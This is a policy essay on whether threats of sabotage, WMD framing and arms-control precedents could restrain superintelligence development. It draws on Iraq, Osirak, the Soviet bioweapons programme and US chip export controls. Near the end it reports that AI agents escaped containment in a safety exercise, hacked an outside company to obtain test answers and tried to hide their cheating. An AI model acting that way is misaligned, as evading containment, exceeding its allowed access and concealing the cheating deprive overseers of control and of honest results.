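Critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough lasting damage. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one from before an attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI's essay. In tabletop exercises that the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. The sample was small, but the result suggests that sabotage would slow frontier development rather than stop it.

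Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a related problem in a 2025 RAND analysis. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails.

Suppose success is worth *W* to the state, sabotage has a probability *p* of stopping the project, and an attack does further harm *C* beyond the loss of the project. If stopping voluntarily is worth 0, carrying on is worth

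(1 − *p*)*W* − *pC*,

so the threat works only if *p* is greater than *W* ÷ (*W* + *C*). If the further harm is a tenth of the value of success, sabotage must be more than 91% likely to work. If the two are equal, 50% is enough. If the state also expects its rival to keep going, stopping is worse than 0 and the threat has to be stronger still.

Attacks confined to AI projects would therefore have to be almost certain to succeed. A less reliable threat would have to include much wider harm, which makes war more likely. MIRI's essay similarly concludes, in terms of deterrence theory, that denying a rival success would probably not be enough and the saboteur would also have to threaten punishment.

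Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. Protecting a project from sabotage would take money and time away from research, and a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. They also think today's projects are easy to damage, because the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily and the chip supply chain is fragile. Mazarr disagrees, at least about a decisive blow, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

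One of the most effective attacks Delaney lists is to set off a few nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, which could damage electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. This would also damage much else that runs on electricity, and would very likely start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

Smaller attacks could also escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war, and the United States might dismiss their threats as a bluff.

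Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself, and that a known sequence of small steps would give both sides time to negotiate. This could help in a slow crisis, but in a fast one each government would be watching for a moment it couldn't clearly identify. The RAND authors feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 after claiming that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction that he might give to al-Qaeda. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), attributes that claim to false statements by defectors and faulty assumptions by American policymakers. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members.

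The claim seemed plausible partly because Iraq had hidden a real weapons programme in the 1980s. American officials were also frightened. In October 2001, weeks after the attacks of September 11, someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and members of Congress, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that an American government scientist had sent the letters, but at first they appeared to come from Islamist terrorists. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no stockpiles, but the invasion went ahead. Officials who think missing a threat would be catastrophic may not be reassured when a search finds nothing, and the same could be true of a search for secret AI projects.

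The WMD claim was not the only cause of the Iraq war, since some senior officials had pushed for an attack on Iraq immediately after September 11. The formal legal case relied on older Security Council resolutions that required Iraq to disarm. No such resolution covers superintelligence, but a treaty banning it would create a similar duty for its members, and therefore a similar argument for using force against a member accused of cheating.

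North Korea had a much more advanced nuclear programme than Iraq, but it has faced sanctions rather than invasion. A WMD claim seems to make force easier to justify mainly against states that have little ability to retaliate. If governments treated superintelligence the same way, a small country with a suspicious data centre would have more to fear than China or the United States.

### The Osirak strike

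On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel said it had acted in self-defence, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the strike made Iraq's nuclear effort more determined and more secret. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and foreign technicians and inspectors would have been watching it. Before the attack, Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm political commitment. After the attack, Saddam backed a secret programme to enrich uranium, which needed no large reactor, and inspectors later failed to spot it.

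Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The reactor might have given Iraq another way to make one, or at least valuable experience. Both sides could be partly right, because the attack closed off one route to a bomb while giving Saddam a stronger reason to look for another. A major war and years of intrusive inspections finally ended the programme.

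An attack on a large data centre could have a similar effect. A government that had left AI to private companies might take over the work, spread it among smaller sites and give it the priority of a wartime project. China and the United States are much richer than Iraq was, so either could probably recover faster. But recovery would require advanced chips, which only a few factories make.

### When a threat would cause delay, secrecy or haste

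The threat of force is most likely to delay a project that needs large sites and equipment that is slow to replace. Losing a large data centre could therefore delay a developer even if it kept copies of its models. The threat would weaken if better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips, or if they learned to train efficiently across many small sites.

The timing of the threat also matters. A government threatened with attack when its project is almost finished has a reason to hurry, since a completed superintelligence might block the attack. MIRI's essay therefore recommends setting red lines much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Rivals could see these activities more easily and would have more time to respond, but the earlier red lines would also delay useful AI.

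A state is more likely to stop if stopping makes it safer. Delaney expects the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, but would be more willing to negotiate if China offered to slow down too. Force would then help enforce a limit on both countries. Without such an offer, a state that gave in would still have to worry about its rival's project.

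Several proposals from 2026 try to prevent attacks without threatening to attack. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, while dispersing, concealing and protecting their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, and says that its strategy is not meant to slow progress. These measures could make war less likely, but concealed and scattered data centres would be harder for treaty inspectors to find.

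Patell and Guest examine how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The promise would be hard to believe, because superintelligence might make the United States too powerful to punish for breaking it, and a later president might have different aims. They think the promise could still help if rivals already doubted that such dominance was possible or that the United States wanted it. A WMD designation would make the promise harder to believe, because the United States would be asking rivals to trust it with something it had officially called a weapon.

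For now, the largest AI projects are visible and vulnerable, but the United States and China have no agreement under which both would stop. Under these conditions, a threat of force might delay a project by some months, but it would give the threatened government more reason to hide the work or speed it up than to end it.

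## When a shared danger has led states to hold back

Governments have sometimes given up a dangerous technology without being threatened with attack. Whether they do may depend on whom they think it endangers. When leaders call a technology a threat to survival, they can mean one country's survival or everyone's.

### A threat to the nation or to humanity

According to securitisation theory, as summarised in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority, usually a political leader, persuades an audience that they will lose something vital unless the government takes exceptional steps. The theory tries to explain why governments treat some real dangers as emergencies and leave others to ordinary politics.

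The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, while about 42,000 died on American roads that year. McGuire writes in a doctoral thesis that the United States came to see terrorism as a threat to the existence of the state. Congress merged 22 agencies into a Department of Homeland Security, and the government detained suspects without trial and greatly expanded surveillance. It left road safety to traffic police and engineers.

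With superintelligence, much depends on what leaders think they are protecting. Leaders protecting the nation usually see a rival as the threat, so the obvious response is to become stronger than the rival, whereas a danger to all humanity threatens the rival too and gives both sides an obvious reason to hold back. Political scientists call an appeal on behalf of all humanity "macrosecuritisation". Lewis-Jones (2025) points out in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that national and human survival overlap, since a policy that ended in the collapse of civilisation wouldn't protect the nation either. But a government that thinks mainly about its rival may not notice the overlap until late.

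Nuclear weapons endanger everyone, and politicians have used that fact to argue both for arms control and for larger arsenals. Calling superintelligence a weapon of mass destruction therefore wouldn't settle whether a government slows development or joins an arms race.

### Sears on great-power rivalry

In his 2023 doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to act on dangers that could end civilisation. No world government can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the decision falls to the great powers. Sears argues that they act when they agree that a danger threatens everyone and matters more than their quarrels. When they fear each other more than the shared danger, they put national power first, and what they do for their own safety can make the shared danger worse.

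Sears looked at ten attempts to rally states against a threat to humanity, including the ozone hole, nuclear winter and climate change. He studied three in depth: the international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014. He used three variables to explain which framing wins:

- how stable the distribution of power among states is;
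- how much influence the domestic groups promoting each framing have over the state, and what those groups want;
- what political leaders believe about the threats they face.

Atomic energy fits the theory well. The American monopoly was new and unlikely to last, and scientists who wanted international control had lost influence to generals and politicians. Stalin was already committed to a Soviet bomb, and the Baruch Plan failed. The biological weapons talks did produce a treaty. Sears found that governments had mostly treated AI as a source of national power. He died in March 2023, so his AI case predates most of the political argument about superintelligence.

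The theory's main weakness is that framing and interests are hard to separate. A country with a lead to defend has a reason to talk about national security, so its language may result from its policy rather than cause it. Scientists persuaded governments that the ozone hole threatened everyone, for example, but chemical companies could also sell substitutes for the gases that caused it, which made restraint cheap. To isolate the effect of framing, a researcher would need a case in which the framing changed but the interests didn't. The three detailed cases can't be compared to isolate it either, because each involves a different technology and different leaders.

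Other scholars explain the same failures differently. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* attributes them to a clash between warnings that humanity's time could run out and the modern assumption that it won't, on which sovereign states depend. Lewis-Jones thinks nuclear powers refuse to disarm partly because of their need for a stable sense of identity, known as ontological security. All three explanations fit the nuclear record, so it can't be used to determine which is right.

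Speaking for humanity also has dangers. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) responded to an earlier paper by Sears by asking whether a policy made in humanity's name would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Exceptional measures taken on behalf of everyone could be harder to challenge than those taken on behalf of one state, because nobody would be outside their reach. The research bans and surveillance in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues are measures of this kind.

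### Two framings of superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) presents superintelligence mainly as a national matter. His position, which he calls "AGI realism", is that the technology is vital to the country's security, that the United States has to stay ahead, and that developers must not bungle the job. He expects the American government to take charge of development in a secret project, and he rejects a pause. He most fears that China will steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion.

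Gideon Futerman, who co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, used Sears's distinction in his reply. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three describe a race with China and only one clearly refers to a risk to the human species. Word counts are a crude measure, but these give a fair picture of whom the essay presents as the enemy.

Futerman's main objection is that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he claims to describe. Once officials believe that national survival depends on being first, they will race even if the rival is far behind, as the Manhattan Project's leaders did after Germany had given up. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires officials to build a lead in the belief that their country's survival depends on it, and then give up some of that lead for safety. Futerman doubts that a security establishment could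 relax in this way. He also finds the case against a pause circular, because Aschenbrenner cites the rivalry with China as a reason not to pause, then treats a pause as impossible when arguing that America must win.

One of Futerman's arguments is weaker now than it was in 2024. At that time, it seemed possible that only a government could afford to develop AGI. If so, keeping AGI out of national security policy would have delayed it by years. Companies have since raised vast sums themselves, so private development no longer looks likely to stall without a government, though a government could still speed it up.

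People who share Aschenbrenner's view can also reply that national security agencies are the ones able to act, because they have the budgets, legal powers and spies. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds, and no appeal to humanity has produced anything as forceful. An agreement to halt development would also need these agencies to check compliance, just as the superpowers used their own spy satellites to check their first nuclear treaties.

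These agencies do have the power to act, and a campaign that avoided them altogether would probably achieve little. But the chip controls restrain a rival and leave American companies free to advance, so they are evidence only that a security establishment can slow a rival, which few people doubted. Futerman accepts that some measures, such as better protection of model weights, are useful, but thinks governments could adopt them through ordinary politics. Futerman also concedes that it is harder to win support with an appeal to humanity, and that there may be too little time for one if Aschenbrenner's forecasts are correct.

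A better test is a case where a great power gave up a weapon of its own, as the United States did with biological weapons in 1969.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for use in war. He ordered the stocks destroyed and limited future work to defence. The announcement didn't mention toxins, the poisons that living things produce. After members of Congress pointed out the omission, he renounced toxins too in February 1970. American and foreign reporters watched the government destroy its agents and munitions, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

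Historians aren't certain why Nixon gave up biological weapons. Criticism of American chemical and biological weapons was growing at home and abroad, and the decision partly addressed it. The armed forces also lost little, because germs were the weapons they valued least. Germs take days to work, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. The government could also keep using herbicides, which American forces were spraying in Vietnam. Concern for humanity and a low opinion of the weapon were both reasons to give it up, so we can't tell from this episode which mattered more.

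The Biological Weapons Convention followed in April 1972, with the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain among the first to sign. It provided for no inspectors, but a member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### The secret Soviet programme

Before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union had decided to enlarge its biological weapons programme. Zilinskas, who with Milton Leitenberg interviewed many of the scientists involved, places the decision between 1969 and 1971.

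The Soviet germ weapons programme had existed since 1928, but by the late 1960s many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories displaced genetics for a generation. Soviet doubts about the usefulness of germ weapons were much like American ones, and Moscow might have given up the programme for the same reasons.

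Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, helped to change this. He knew that Western scientists were learning to transfer genes between organisms, and he wanted money for Soviet biology to catch up. In one story, possibly invented, he said the party's Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Vladimir Pasechnik, who later defected, had heard from friends that Ovchinnikov wrote to the committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to use the new methods for weapons. The memorandum was reportedly modelled on one from 1938, in which a physicist urged Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons.

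If these accounts are right, the attention effect was deliberate, and a scientist described genetic engineering as a weapon because that was the surest way to get it funded. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, argued for it within the General Staff. Both said that the Americans would turn genetic engineering into weapons if the Soviet Union did not do so first.

Nixon's renunciation should have weakened this argument, but many Soviet officials did not believe it. KGB officers told weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories, which the US government was converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Some officials assumed that the work had moved to universities and drug companies.

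American actions had made disbelief easier. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake by the United States", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 1970 a US Army journal published an article about weapons that might affect only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers would have read it as a sign of official approval, because a similar article in a Soviet military journal would have been one. Chinese analysts could make the same mistake with an American speech or law that called superintelligence a weapon.

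The heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew that the American programme had ended. They had little reason to correct the generals, since military intelligence regularly exaggerated American strength to help the armed forces get money. More openness from Washington might therefore have removed only the sincere disbelief, and not the disbelief that persisted because it was convenient.

The new programme became the largest in the world. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, many of them under Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, describes more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan in *Biohazard*. Scientists there altered bacteria and viruses to make them more infectious, deadlier or hardier. Foreign governments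 learned the programme's full extent only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

The UN had classed biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction since 1948, and a treaty banning them came into force in 1975, but neither stopped the Soviet programme. Zilinskas reports that the Soviet government classified the programme more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and it confirmed a decision the United States had already made to give up its biological weapons. Zilinskas's account of why Moscow went ahead is partly inference, because the documents are still secret and most of the people interviewed were too junior to have seen the decision made.

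President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have denied it, and three military institutes remain closed to outsiders. The convention still has no inspectors. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told members on 7 December 2026 that the convention provides no way to verify compliance.

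### The inspected ban on chemical weapons

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. They watched members destroy their declared stocks, and none were left by 2023. Some states still cheated. Syria joined in 2013 but kept part of its arsenal and used chemical weapons again. Inspectors gathered the evidence, and other governments knew within months or a few years. By contrast, the Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden for nearly two decades.

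Inspections explain only part of the difference. Governments negotiated the chemical ban as the Cold War was ending, when the superpowers placed little value on the weapons. Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist whom Zilinskas quotes, said that chemical weapons had lost their significance once nuclear weapons arrived. Even so, the Soviet Union had kept thousands of tons because it would not concede superiority to the Americans. States can still refuse to give up a weapon alone when they don't want it very much, and inspections made it possible for both sides to give up chemical weapons together.

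### When arms control works

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) look for a pattern in attempts to control weapons, from ancient poisons to cluster bombs. They conclude that success depends on whether states want control and whether it is feasible.

States weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which includes the suffering it causes, its harm to civilians and its tendency to start wars or upset the political order. Military value usually matters more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but the countries that have them consider them too useful to give up. Chemical weapons have some military value, since an army that fears gas has to fight in masks and protective suits, but most states think the suffering and the risk of retaliation outweigh this advantage.

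Feasibility has four parts:

- Everyone must understand what is forbidden.
- States must be able to obey the rule in practice.
- They must be able to tell whether others are obeying it.
- The number of states whose agreement is essential should be small.

Complete bans have worked better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the Second World War, states tried to limit bombing and submarine attacks to certain targets, but both limits failed. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both countries abandoned the restraint they had shown towards cities.

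Fear that an enemy will respond in kind seems to restrain states much more than a treaty's legal status does. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

They discuss military AI as a whole and think a ban on all of it would be about as practical as a nineteenth-century promise not to use industrial technology in war. They are more hopeful about narrow limits on particular uses. They don't examine a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would be narrow in that it would cover only the most capable systems, but it would forbid something useful for far more than fighting.

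### Five conditions and superintelligence

Taken together, these criteria and cases suggest that states are more likely to hold back under five conditions, each of which someone could check before a treaty exists:

1. The danger falls on the builder. Leaders expect the technology to harm their own country even if they get it first.
2. The prize looks small or unusable. Military planners and economic ministries would lose little by going without it.
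3. The line is clear. Experts from rival states, given the same project, would agree on whether it was allowed.
4. Cheating is visible. A government would probably discover a violation early enough to respond.
5. The leaders bind themselves. The states most able to build the technology accept the limits they want for others.

| Condition | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Superpower nuclear arsenals | Superintelligence |
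|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to the builder | Through retaliation | Through accidents and spread | Through retaliation | Disputed |
| Small or unusable prize | Mostly | Washington thought so; Moscow changed its mind | No | No, unless nobody could control it |
| Clear line | Mostly | Blurred by defensive research | Yes, for launchers | For compute, but only for a time |
| Visible cheating | Mostly | No | Mostly | For large training runs, but not research |
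| Leaders bound | Yes | On paper | To ceilings, not a ban | No |
| Result | Declared stocks destroyed, some cheating | A large secret programme | Large arsenals, later cuts | Open |

The conditions come from a handful of cases and are not a formula. Strength in one can also partly make up for weakness in another. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets had no inspectors, but armies had little reason to cheat because they could do without the bullets. The more valuable a technology is, the stronger the other conditions have to be.

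Danger to the people building a weapon leads a government to stop only if the government thinks distance, discipline or better equipment can't contain it. In 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of the Soviet army's biological institute, unknowingly infected himself with plague while developing a vaccine. He travelled to Moscow and infected two other people, and all three died. Officials responded by moving the institute to an island.

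Experts disagree about whether superintelligence poses such a danger. Those who expect loss of control think that no laboratory could safely contain a system much more intelligent than the people running it. Others expect better training and testing to make the risk manageable, which gives governments a reason to fund more safety research and continue development. Mutual restraint would also require both leading governments to take the danger seriously, since one that dismissed it would have reason to keep going even if the other stopped.

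States are more likely to hold back when they have little to gain from a weapon, and this is the condition superintelligence meets least well. Lamberth and Scharre observe that many militaries regard AI as a "game-changing" technology and may therefore refuse to limit it. They add that officials who believe AI is superhumanly precise and reliable could be less likely to see it as dangerous. Talk of a superweapon could encourage that belief.

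Some critics of AGI realism think the military benefits of advanced AI are smaller than they look. Most wars are limited, and the better-armed side often loses interest before it wins, as the United States did in Afghanistan. This argument is reasonable for ordinary advances in AI but less reassuring for superintelligence, which might change how much a state must sacrifice to win. Even a superintelligence with no military use would offer new medicines and great wealth, whereas a stock of anthrax offered nothing to anyone outside the armed forces.

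Superintelligence would be of no use to a state if nobody could control it. Officials convinced of the first condition would therefore have much less trouble with the second, while unconvinced officials would see a bigger prize than any weapon in the historical cases.

**A clear line.** Scharre and Lamberth note that "no AI" is a far vaguer rule than "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI. A limit on training compute is much clearer, but rules about technical details can fail when technology changes. In 1899 states banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but the wording allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. A compute limit would have a similar gap if a developer reached a dangerous capability with a training run below it.

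For new technologies, Scharre and Lamberth recommend rules about purpose, like the successful ban on lasers designed to blind people. But such a rule, like the chemical and biological treaties, would do little to prevent loss of control. A ban on superintelligence would probably need a numerical limit that experts could tighten quickly, and the states involved would have to trust those experts.

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that inspectors checking for cheating on an AI treaty would face many of the problems nuclear inspectors have faced. They would have to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and keep track of equipment with peaceful uses across a whole country. The study adds that states are probably less willing to accept burdensome inspections for AI because they treat its dangers as less of a priority,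 though this could change as the dangers become more pressing.

Lamberth and Scharre point out that if a legal system differs from an illegal one only in its code, a state could change the code after the inspectors leave. They see more promise in controlling large quantities of chips. Such controls could work even if some chips leaked, because a violator would need a great many.

Under present methods, a project to build superintelligence would be easier to detect than the Soviet germ programme, because it would need very large data centres. But Biopreparat hid weapons work inside an ordinary drug industry, and a secret AI project could hide inside the commercial AI industry in the same way. If efficiency gains let developers build superintelligence with a few hundred chips, inspectors would find such a project about as hard to detect as biological weapons are today.

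**Leaders who bind themselves.** An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier training for now. That is encouraging, since the superpowers managed to conclude treaties with complicated rules during the Cold War partly because only two governments had to agree. Lamberth and Scharre think that limits on AI in general would need the agreement of many countries because AI is so widespread, but frontier training is far more concentrated.

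Neither country has accepted a binding halt, and the biological case suggests it would be risky for one to stop first and hope the other follows. Nixon could act alone because the United States lost little and kept its nuclear deterrent. A president who stopped American work on superintelligence would give up much more, and Chinese officials might suspect, as Soviet officials did in 1972, that the work had only moved elsewhere. Inspections on both sides from the first day would do more to ease that suspicion than a public announcement.

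A treaty among the other states would not be a substitute. Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who doubts that a ban can be called successful if the states that make the weapon stay out. Even if more than a hundred countries renounced superintelligence, the laboratories most likely to build it could all stay open.

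## How governments and the public have responded to warnings about AI

The United States and China, the two countries whose restraint matters most, have heard many warnings about AI since 2023. If warnings lead governments to hold back, we would expect these two to have set binding limits on the most capable systems, and if warnings make governments race, to have started or enlarged programmes to build those systems.

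The US government has mostly asked American companies for promises, while putting binding restrictions on the chips that Chinese companies can use. It has also encouraged faster development at home. This record does not neatly fit either the prediction of a slowdown or the prediction of an arms race.

| Date | What came first | What the US government did | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Warnings about China's military use of AI | Restricted exports of advanced chips | Restrains a rival |
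| July to October 2023 | ChatGPT's success and the extinction statement | Obtained voluntary pledges, then required reports on the largest training runs | Mild restraint at home, partly withdrawn in 2025 |
| November 2025 | Calls for an AI Manhattan Project | Started a national programme of AI for science | Speeds development |
| June 2026 | Worry that security agencies were moving too slowly | Ordered faster military and intelligence use of AI | Speeds use, and perhaps development |
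| September to October 2026 | Escaped AI agents and warnings from laboratory staff | Signed a voluntary accord and set up a task force | Mild restraint at home |
| November 2026 | Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres | Required licences for those chips | Restrains a rival |

Timing alone doesn't show that a warning caused the action that followed it. ChatGPT's commercial success and the rivalry with China would have drawn governments into AI even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Few officials have called superintelligence itself a weapon of mass destruction, so the record is better evidence about the effects of warnings in general than about the effects of the WMD label.

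### The extinction statement of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI. The statement compares the danger of AI to that of nuclear war, but it doesn't call AI a weapon or propose a policy.

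In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained safety pledges from seven leading AI companies. Eight more companies made pledges in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry. The order set no limit on the size of a training run, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

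Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks. The British government set up an institute to test frontier models. It also tripled its planned spending on AI supercomputers for researchers to £300 million, so people can cite the summit as evidence either that warnings slow AI development or that they fuel an arms race.

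The extinction statement was probably only part of the reason for these responses. Britain had promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, a month before the statement, and the White House had summoned the heads of the leading companies in early May.

International interest in safety later faded. At the 2026 summit in New Delhi, governments stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, said this change of tone was in line with the Trump administration's views. The American reporting rule lasted only 15 months. The most prominent warning in the field's history was followed by fairly weak restraint, but not by a crash programme.

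### The call for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a crash AI programme. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI projects the highest priority for supplies. Its warning was about China. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that the country was racing towards AGI, though critics complained that the commission had offered little evidence.

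Two years later, the United States has no publicly known government programme to build AGI. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created in November 2025 with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Its goal, however, is scientific discovery. The Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data so that AI can speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials.

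In June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI sooner, and to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that the systems must be "robust, steerable, controllable". The memorandum is mainly about using AI, but military contracts also give companies money and a reason to build more.

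This is weaker evidence for the attention effect than one might expect, because Congress did not fund a race to AGI even when an official body directly asked it to. Congress may have seen no need, since companies were already funding one. In January 2025 Trump stood beside company leaders as they announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, many times the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost.

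### Chip export rules and their effects

The strictest American controls on AI are aimed at China, and they began before the public argument about extinction. In October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. One of its stated reasons was that China could use the technology to produce military systems, including weapons of mass destruction. AI policy therefore already uses the term WMD, but applies it to weapons that AI chips might help someone design rather than to AI itself. The warnings that preceded the rule were also about China. In 2021 an official commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, later a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, urged the United States to stay two generations ahead in chipmaking.

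The US government tightened its limits on chip exports to China in 2023 and 2024, then started to bargain over them. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. By August it had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 for a 25% share. Officials would probably not have agreed to such terms if they saw the chips as comparable to uranium.

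The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad, which let them use chips they could not import.

Some evidence suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot, another leading Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access completely. Chinese companies have an interest in complaining about the rules, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast, but both accounts are consistent with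 a shortage of chips.

DeepSeek trained the model underlying DeepSeek-R1 on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export rule and that Washington banned only in October 2023. R1 is the usual counterexample to the claim that export controls slow AI development. Its success is good evidence that the 2022 rule had gaps, but it shows little about how a laboratory would do without such chips.

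The controls have also encouraged China to make its own chips. Beijing had subsidised its chip industry since at least 2014, so it already wanted independence, but the American restrictions gave private companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip even after Washington allowed its sale. That October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

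Chinese factories could not immediately fill the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Analysts had estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s to China in 2024. The controls therefore seem to have slowed Chinese laboratories in the short term while speeding up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that could eventually make the controls useless. That industry would also make a later treaty harder to enforce, because inspectors could no longer rely on a few foreign suppliers.

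### Warnings from the laboratories and bills in Congress

The 2026 warnings were more specific than the 2023 warning because they followed real failures. In July the public learned that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios reports that the agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment, and that they tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

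On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". One of his posts received 24 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important employees still at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies drew even more attention to the subject (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, 2026).

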